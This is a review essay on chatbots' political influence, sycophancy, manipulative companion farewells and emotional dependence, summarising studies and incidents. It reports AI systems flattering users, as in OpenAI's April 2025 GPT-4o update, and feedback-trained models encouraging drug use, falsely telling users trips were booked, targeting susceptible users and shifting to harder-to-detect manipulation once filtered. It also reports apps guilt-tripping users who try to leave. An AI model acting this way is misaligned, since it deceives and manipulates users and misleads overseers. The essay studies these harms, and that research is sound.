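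Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. About 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, were requests for advice on whom or what to vote for.

On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). More than 5% concerned elections or voting, around ten times the September share. Most people still wanted information, such as where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures.

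Claude's users may not be typical of the country. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on an October Pew survey in which 8% of American adults, or roughly 20 million people, said they were using chatbots for information about the elections.

A yearly average understates the opportunity for steering because political questions cluster just before the vote, when an effect has little time to fade, and because people seek the most advice on contests they probably know least about. Velez and colleagues counter that users who bring up politics probably follow it more closely than most voters, and that such people's opinions are usually harder to shift. Their argument seems more convincing for a Senate race than for a judicial election, where even a keen voter may not recognise the names.

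Some voters delegated much of the work of choosing candidates to chatbots. Robert Siebelink, a Californian facing 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Adam Johnson of West Virginia spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). ChatGPT said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose.

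Johnson called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that pushes people further the way they already lean, leaving them more confident without teaching them much. Neither this effect nor factual errors require a sponsor. The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates.

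### Campaigns and the sources chatbots use

To reach these voters, campaign strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots seem more likely to use, such as bullet points, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. This is called generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, which aims to get websites to the top of search results. Candidates who speak often in the local press and on social media probably have an advantage too, because a chatbot can find their views more easily.

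Some campaign efforts to influence chatbots' answers may help voters. A candidate for county judge who posts a clear list of positions, for example, gives the chatbot something accurate to summarise. The concern is that a campaign could plant slanted material about an opponent when few other sources contradict it. Planted documents helped to mislead people in *The Illusion of Choice*, though on invented tasks. Velez and colleagues think that biased sources could have larger effects than those they measured. There is little evidence so far on whether campaigns' efforts change chatbots' answers, let alone votes.

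This kind of influence would also be hard to police, because an operator could truthfully say that it gave its chatbot no political instructions, and a published system prompt would confirm it.

### Do warnings protect people?

A short warning can weaken political persuasion considerably. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can sound confident, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. A chatbot then argued against each participant's view on housing or one of 15 other political questions.

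Across both experiments combined, the warning cut the chatbot's effect by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 59%. This was a reduction of only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots hadn't moved people very far to begin with. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue protected them no better than the general warning alone. An operator or a school could therefore give a general warning without knowing who was trying to steer the chatbot or in which direction.

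The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall. But Orchinik and Rand tested it only with chatbots that were trying to persuade. It might make people equally resistant to a chatbot that gave them a fair account, and they leave that question to future research.

In experiments with writing assistants, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told people about the assistant's bias before or after they wrote, but the warnings did not reduce the shift in people's attitudes. One possible reason is that people who accept a suggested sentence have made the argument in their own post, whereas people in a conversation can treat the chatbot's argument as someone else's.

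The consent form in the UBI experiment may also have acted as a mild warning. Even if it halved the stealth effect, the effect without it would still be only about 0.07 SD across the whole group. But participants had read the form weeks before the arguments began, while Orchinik and Rand's participants saw their warning just before a single conversation. If a notice appeared above every chat, users might soon start to ignore it.

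## Why do chatbots flatter users and keep them talking?

The chatbots that argued for a sponsored novel or against a basic income were following instructions. Flattery usually occurs without such instructions and most likely comes from training.

### How ratings become flattery

Suppose Dana tells a chatbot that she was tired and skipped her sister's birthday dinner without calling, and asks whether that was wrong. A candid reply would be that her tiredness is understandable, but her sister was probably waiting and a short apology would help. A flattering reply would be that respecting her own limits takes strength, and that people who love her will understand.

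Say that 60 out of 100 raters choose the flattering reply during preference training. The model that stands in for the raters, known as a reward model, learns to score each reply so that the gap between the scores matches their choices:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

As in the flight experiment, σ turns any number into a probability. A 60% preference for the flattering reply corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4, so the candid reply might score 1.0 and the flattering one 1.4.

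Training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. In the textbook version of this procedure, full training gives:

odds of flattery after training = odds before × e^(score gap ÷ β)

Here e is about 2.72 and β is the strength of the penalty. If the model was equally likely to write either reply before this training, and β is 0.2, the odds become e², or about 7.4 to 1. The chatbot now flatters Dana 88% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred the flattering reply. Training can therefore turn a modest preference into a strong habit. It can also lead the chatbot to flatter users when they ask questions that no rater saw, because the reward model scores replies to those questions too.

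*Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues in which human raters, and models trained on their ratings, often preferred flattering answers to truthful corrections. It also cites a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that models trained to be warm and empathic are more sycophantic, so a developer could make a model more flattering while trying only to make it kinder.

Ratings may not be the only cause of flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) notes an early finding by Perez and colleagues that larger models more often repeat a user's preferred answer, and some of that tendency could come from the text used in pre-training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), as its title suggests, disputes the usual explanation. It tracks sycophancy through the stages of training by testing whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, whether it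 adopts the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image. The formula above allows for both causes. If pre-training had already made flattery three times as likely as candour, the same raters would raise the odds to about 22 to 1.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

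The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The invented scores below show how that could happen with the two replies to Dana.

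| Reply | Main signal | User feedback | Total if feedback counts for 10% | Total if feedback counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Neither reply has changed, and the main signal still favours candour. The flattering reply wins only because user feedback counts for more.

This kind of feedback is especially likely to reward flattery because users often give it before they see the results of following a reply. Dana would click thumbs-up at midnight, before she found out how her sister felt about the dinner. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

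OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

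By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had realised something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users like the model.

### An earlier warning

Five months before the update, researchers had shown that training on users' feedback could produce behavior worse than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

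In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. In another, users asked an assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that it had. At the start, the main model almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence, and the booking assistant was telling users it had booked trips when it hadn't.

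Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions, and it gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not present the susceptible users as gullible.

This kind of targeting is a particular risk when models are trained on feedback from users. A model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average. But when users rate replies, the model also has what they have said about themselves, and it can learn from this which users to flatter.

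Adding ordinary safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more, but the booking assistant then learned to talk people out of travelling, which was harder to detect than a false confirmation. Scores on standard sycophancy tests often didn't change after the harmful training, and they didn't change at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

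All the users in the experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad advice. The experiments therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. Still, training can have this effect when only 2% of users behave this way, so a company with millions of users can't safely assume that it has too few of them.

### How much models flatter in late 2026

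Flattery remains common in recent models. *FIGS* (2026), a test published in September, put eight models through 390 conversations that invited sycophancy. The failure rate ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight models failed about half the time or more. The researchers chose situations where flattery was likely, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

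*FIGS* also includes 110 conversations in which some validation is appropriate, to catch models that avoid flattery by being cold. Grok, the least flattering model, failed 26.4% of these, while the other seven failed at most 5.5%.

An instruction to be more factual reduced flattery but made all eight models colder. Gemini's failure rate on conversations that called for validation rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 1.8% to 12.8%. Anthropic reported a milder trade-off in June 2026. Its new Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising. Either fault could hurt someone as lonely as Dana.

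Chatbots may also behave differently in tests than in the apps people use. Researchers often send questions through the developer interface, which lacks the app's system prompt and features. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts both ways and found that social sycophancy differed.

### What flattery does to people

The main experiments come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so "49% more often than humans". This appears to mean percentage points, since it matches the average gap across three sets of questions: 48 for everyday advice, 51 for posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 47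 for statements about harmful acts. If so, the models endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time on everyday advice, compared with 39% for people.

The 51% rate in the forum test might reflect poor moral judgement as much as a tendency to please users. The researchers picked posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero by design. According to the 2025 preprint, each model had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have sided with the writer half the time. The everyday advice figure leaves out replies that took no clear side, which made up more than two-thirds of a typical model's replies.

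Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows how people who got approving replies differed from those who got disapproving ones, in points on seven-point scales.

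| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends | Would use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had opinions about them. One conversation still raised their sense of being in the right by about 25% and reduced their willingness to make amends by about 10%. Of the participants who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

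These judgements depended on whether the reply took the person's side. A friendly tone made no significant difference, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain their effect. For example, if a reply doesn't mention that Dana's sister was waiting at the restaurant, Dana has less reason to call her.

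People rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. Many called it objective or fair. Preference training turns judgements like these into rewards.

However, the experiments compared flattery with harsh criticism. According to the preprint, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people feel worse about themselves, since most people would rather not return to an adviser who condemns them. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval. Gentler criticism, like the candid reply to Dana, might drive away far fewer users. The experiments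 also measured intentions after a single conversation, so they don't show whether flattered people apologise less or return more.

### Does memory bring people closer?

Product features can add to the effects of training. A chatbot with memory can ask Dana the next evening whether she has spoken to her sister, which may seem more caring than starting fresh. It can also remember what she likes to hear. OpenAI reported that memory had made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased flattery in general.

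*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested memory and other forms of personalisation at Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for relationship advice. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another group's received a profile based on a survey, and a third group's received no information about them.

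Repeated use seems to have affected how close people felt to the chatbot more than personalisation did. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session on the researchers' scale, but personalisation made no detectable difference. Average closeness was 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the survey profile and 4.16 with neither. People noticed the personalisation, so the chatbots were using the information they had.

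Memory may have encouraged people to reveal more. Everyone disclosed more personal details as the days went on, but the number rose faster in the memory group, by about 0.25 per session compared with 0.16 in the group without personalisation. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

The results provide little evidence about a chatbot that has remembered three months of conversations. Akbulut and colleagues also removed one likely source of attachment by instructing the model not to heighten the emotional tone of a conversation, as it sometimes had in a pilot. Their experiment therefore tested memory in a fairly restrained chatbot, and commercial chatbots may be less restrained.

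### Personas that don't want to say goodbye

Many companion chatbots have a name, a personality and apparent needs of their own. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that such personas can make a chatbot hard to leave in two ways. Users turn to it for comfort, and when it seems distressed, they also feel an urge to look after it.

Some users say goodbye before they leave a chatbot, which makes that moment fairly easy to study. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chat logs. They then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that used emotional pressure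 to keep the user from leaving.

Such pressure appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, a wellbeing app, had none. The paper's average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the chatbot would suffer, hinted at something worth staying for, or described the chatbot grabbing the user by the arm.

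De Freitas and colleagues tested whether this works by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
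| Polite goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 | 0.93 |

The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, though the increase in average messages was nearly 16-fold. The multiple is so large because people who got a polite goodbye sent almost no messages afterwards. In absolute terms, the best tactic added about three messages and 80 seconds.

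People stayed out of curiosity when promised one more thing, and partly out of anger when faced with the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Of 250 people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, as though Jessie had feelings to hurt. If a company counted their messages as engagement, its figures would include these attempts to leave.

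Follow-up questions are a milder way to prolong a chat. They often help, as when a chatbot asks Dana what is keeping her awake, but they also give her a reason to reply. In the audit, about a fifth of the manipulative farewells pressed the user with questions. A reminder on her phone could even restart a conversation she had managed to end, though these experiments tested only messages within a chat.

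### How unintended is it?

OpenAI has promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Its account of the GPT-4o update is consistent with that promise but does not fully confirm it. Before a release, OpenAI runs trials that track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, people's choices between two replies, and "usage patterns". A company can watch usage to find faults without trying to increase it. But the April update shows that a company can base a launch decision on measures of what users like, even if nobody has set a target for hours of use.

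Critics think the pressure is more direct. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that companies have strong incentives to optimise for time spent, messages sent and return visits, and that these incentives make chatbots more flattering. De Freitas likewise notes that companion apps typically earn money from engagement. At the time of the audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and every app except Flourish sold paid extras. These facts establish a motive, but Shi and colleagues rely on published research rather than internal documents recording company targets.

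They also quote Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. The family alleges that ChatGPT presented itself as the boy's closest confidant. This allegation is about what the chatbot wrote, so even if true, it would not show that OpenAI had set a target for his use. Better evidence would be internal records of which metrics could lead the company to approve or block a launch, what staff received bonuses for, and what they knew about flattery when they made those decisions.

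OpenAI probably did not intend the flattery of April 2025, since it withdrew the update within days, but it probably could have foreseen it. OpenAI acknowledges that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and Williams and colleagues had already published their results. Developers that train on thumbs-up ratings now have a public example of what can go wrong.

The companion apps are harder to judge because the audit can't show whether anyone intended the replies that pressure users to stay. A model playing a jealous lover may produce them because it was trained on a lot of romantic fiction, and users created many of the characters on Character.ai. But a company can test how its chatbot responds to goodbyes as easily as the researchers did, and Flourish's results suggest that the pressure is avoidable.

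Firms may remove some of this manipulation out of commercial interest. In the final experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to quit the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A firm that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to stop its chatbot from begging or coercing users to stay. It has less reason to remove farewells that promise one more thing, which kept people longest and drew a negative reaction from only about 4% of those who wrote back.

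## Do chatbots make people emotionally dependent or lonelier?

A farewell that keeps someone in a chat for another minute doesn't make them dependent. Dana might like her nightly conversations and forget them by morning, or open the app at eleven each night out of habit. If she turned to the chatbot whenever she was upset and missed it when the service went down, she would be attached to it, as people are to friends and pets. Attachment becomes harmful dependence when losing the chatbot would cause her serious distress, or when using it crowds out sleep, work or time with her sister.

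### How researchers measure dependence

Most studies use questionnaires. In their joint research on ChatGPT, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used four: the ULS-8 for loneliness, the LSNS-6 for contact with family and friends, the ADS-9 for emotional dependence, and the PCUS for problematic use, which roughly means compulsive or unhealthy use. Researchers average each person's answers into a score. A score is not a diagnosis, and a group's average can rise by a statistically significant amount without anyone in it becoming dependent.

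Usage records avoid the problem of people misjudging themselves, but they show how much someone uses a chatbot better than they show why.

Researchers can also study how users react when a company changes a chatbot. De Freitas describes an analysis of Reddit posts written before and after two changes: Replika's removal of erotic roleplay and OpenAI's move to GPT-5. Both provoked a backlash, but Replika's users showed more sadness and more often wrote as though they had lost the companion entirely. In a survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than anything else they were asked about, including other technologies, except a pet.

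*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) found similar grief over model updates in 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Many members had started using a chatbot for something practical, not to find a relationship. They often reported benefits, above all less loneliness, though some described themselves as dependent. The researchers could collect only the top-ranked posts, so dramatic and happy stories are probably overrepresented. Grief is good evidence of attachment but not of harm, since people also grieve for pets that were good for them.

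### A small group of heavy users

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check more than 3 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional use, such as loneliness, affection and pet names. No one read the conversations. The researchers, who included OpenAI staff, focused on heavy users of the voice mode, meaning anyone who had ranked among its top 1,000 users on at least one day.

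The researchers looked closely at about 6,000 of these people. For most people, most signs almost never appeared, often in fewer than 1% of conversations. The signs appeared regularly among the top tenth of users, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. Over time they mostly became rarer or stayed level, but they became more common in a small group. The records can't show what caused these trends.

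An average across all users would hide this group. Selecting people by how many messages they send may also miss some who are at risk, such as someone who talks to ChatGPT for only ten minutes a night but has stopped confiding in anyone else.

### Four weeks with an assigned chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the same collaboration. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100 for finishing. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal conversations ("Help me reflect on my most treasured memory"), non-personal ones (such as learning to budget) or conversations about whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

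In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of these assignments on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results, whichever group they were in.

People chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the link between heavy use and worse results is only a correlation. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also points out that the associations with heavy use were small.

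Early reports of the trial gave a different impression. Phang and colleagues' summary says that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users once the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment is risky because the assigned chatbot could affect how long people talked. If an engaging voice made people talk longer, and talking longer made them lonelier, comparing only people with equal usage would hide that harm. This may have happened to some extent, since the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic.

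The trial may have missed some effects. Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 finished, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so they would have missed any earlier change. On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less by the end of the month, but they all used ChatGPT. Without a comparison group that had no chatbot, the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

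### Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or, as a control group, playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study.

The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering friendships, support and belonging), or in how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company or support, but by the third week the difference was no longer significant. The trial doesn't show whether such a wish would lead people to see friends or return to the chatbot.

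With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more. It is therefore decent evidence against a large effect on loneliness over three weeks, but it provides little evidence about whether there was a small one.

Four weeks after the trial, 40 of the 65 people in the word-game group who answered a follow-up survey had continued playing, while 14 of 65 in the Replika group had continued using the chatbot. So Replika was less habit-forming than Wordle for people who had been assigned to it. We can't infer much from this about people who seek out a companion. Continued use is also a measure of habit rather than attachment, because someone could play Wordle every morning for years and hardly mind if it disappeared.

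People can also become attached to a chatbot without becoming dependent on it, at least by the usual scales. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot about their feelings for five weeks, while 60 others used AI as usual. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, the first group became more attached but not more dependent.

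### Varying how much the chatbot seeks a relationship

The most informative trial so far changed the chatbot's behaviour in measured doses. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, worked with an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, which covers things like joking, expressing emotion, claiming life experience and taking a personal interest in the user. They then added some multiple of it while the model wrote:

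internal state = ordinary internal state + λ × relationship-seeking direction

The five settings of λ range from −1, which is cold and formal, to +1, which is very warm. At 0, the model behaves as usual. A user can talk a chatbot out of an instruction in its system prompt, but the λ adjustment is harder to override.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the settings and to a topic, either personal and emotional matters or government policy. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm settings (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0) on scales from 0 to 100.

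| Measure | Warm minus cold (points) | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Warm chatbots' lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Little change |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm chatbots |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm chatbots |
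| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at the start and end only |

People using warm chatbots therefore enjoyed them less over time, while their sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction research, which separates liking something from wanting it. A person can keep wanting something that gives them less and less pleasure. But most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be ordinary sadness at the end of a daily routine.

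Talking about emotions rather than policy raised people's reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points, while using a warm chatbot rather than a cold one raised it by only 2.7 points. Even a chatbot that isn't especially warm might therefore encourage reliance if people regularly talk to it about their troubles.

To measure behavior as well as questionnaire answers, the researchers let people spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The paper describes them as twice as likely to do so as people in a separate trial who had used it only once, but this is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. It implies that about 28% said goodbye after a single use. Saying goodbye is only weak evidence that warmth causes attachment, because users of the coldest chatbot also did it often, and the difference between warm and cold settings was not significant.

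Enjoyment, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because people found so much emotion from a machine off-putting. The researchers placed 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, and the typical 2025 release scored about 0.28, more than halfway to that peak. Preference training could make models even warmer, because raters usually judge single conversations and warm chatbots were most appealing at the first meeting.

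Using a warm chatbot for a month, rather than a cold one, had no measurable effect on people's mental health or social connection. The difference was 0.00 SD (margin of error ±0.05) on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, and a non-significant 0.04 SD on loneliness and social connection. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but this boost shrank over the month.

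People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD. Compared with people who had used the chatbot only once, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional group may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed, though people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

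The researchers found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one extra person shows this pattern, or one in every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. They call these figures the "number needed to harm", a medical term that seems too strong because the pattern is only a possible warning sign of dependence and the trial found no damage to health from warmth.

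### Relief from loneliness

The best evidence of benefit comes from measuring loneliness right before and after a chat. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Participants had expected less relief than they got. The AI companion seemed to help mainly because it made them feel heard.

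The relief came back each day over a week of use, but it did not build up. Like a painkiller, a companion chatbot can be worth using even if it doesn't cure loneliness. An hour of feeling less lonely is valuable to Dana at one in the morning, when nobody she knows is awake.

Results from longer use are mixed. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which students given a companion chatbot designed for well-being became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students given nothing. But any daily activity meant to help them might have produced some of that benefit.

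Texting another person may relieve loneliness more than texting a chatbot. *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered comparison of daily texting with a supportive chatbot and with a randomly chosen person. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that texting the person reduced loneliness over time. De Freitas says the chatbot reduced it less, but objects that the human pairs had briefly met face to face and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both objections are fair, though meeting in person is part of what a chatbot can't offer. Still, it is easier to install a chatbot than to find a stranger willing to text every day.

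### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

Trials rarely last more than a few weeks. To study longer periods, researchers survey the same people several times and see which change comes first. In simplified form, they fit two equations:

loneliness now = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use

chatbot use now = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness

If b is positive, then among people who were equally lonely at the start, those who used chatbots more became lonelier. If d is positive, then among people who used chatbots equally at the start, the lonelier ones came to use them more. Both can be true at once, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would reinforce each other.

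In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

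One possible explanation is that scores on the broader measure barely change over a few months, which leaves little for chatbot use to predict. Answers to a single question vary with passing moods, so they can reflect smaller changes but are also noisier. Another possibility is that chatbots make people feel more isolated without causing them to lose relationships. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

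The equations also rely on the strong assumption that no third factor affects both chatbot use and loneliness, one after the other. Suppose Dana gets divorced in March. She starts talking to the chatbot in April, and by July the friends she shared with her husband have stopped calling. The surveys would show chatbot use rising first and loneliness following, although the divorce caused both. Researchers can adjust for a divorce if they ask about it, but not for events they don't know about.

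### Less time with other people

Chatbots might reduce well-being by taking up time that people would otherwise spend together. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to still do so, and were more likely to have started using it for companionship. Continued heavy use was associated with lower well-being, and people who used it more spent less time with others in person.

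The researchers estimate how much of the link runs through in-person time by multiplying two associations:

−0.17 (chatbot use and time with people) × 0.14 (time with people and well-being) ≈ −0.02

So someone whose use was one standard deviation (SD) higher would have well-being about 0.02 SD lower by this route, a difference too small for most trials to detect. After the researchers accounted for in-person time, the remaining association between use and well-being was not significant.

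The order of events in this chain is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person time only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being. If Dana's friends moved away and she then turned to a chatbot, the numbers would be the same, but cause and effect would be reversed. Chatbot use at the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being at the second.

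Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Those who returned had lower well-being at the start and used the chatbot less intensively. The researchers corrected for such differences statistically, but they could correct only for characteristics they had measured. They counted 108 people who had stopped using chatbots as having zero use, and got similar results when they excluded them.

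Heavy use could still plausibly reduce time with other people, because two hours with a chatbot are taken from other activities. Whether this matters depends on what the chatbot replaces. A user who gives up phone calls with her sister loses more than one who gives up television.

### Why short trials and long surveys can disagree

A trial and a survey can reach different conclusions about the same person and both be right. Suppose Dana rates her loneliness at 7 out of 10 before a chat and 5 right after it. A trial that compares those two ratings will find that the chatbot helps. But if her usual evening rating rises from 7 to 7.5 over the year as she sees fewer people, a yearly survey will find that she has become lonelier, even though each chat made her feel better.

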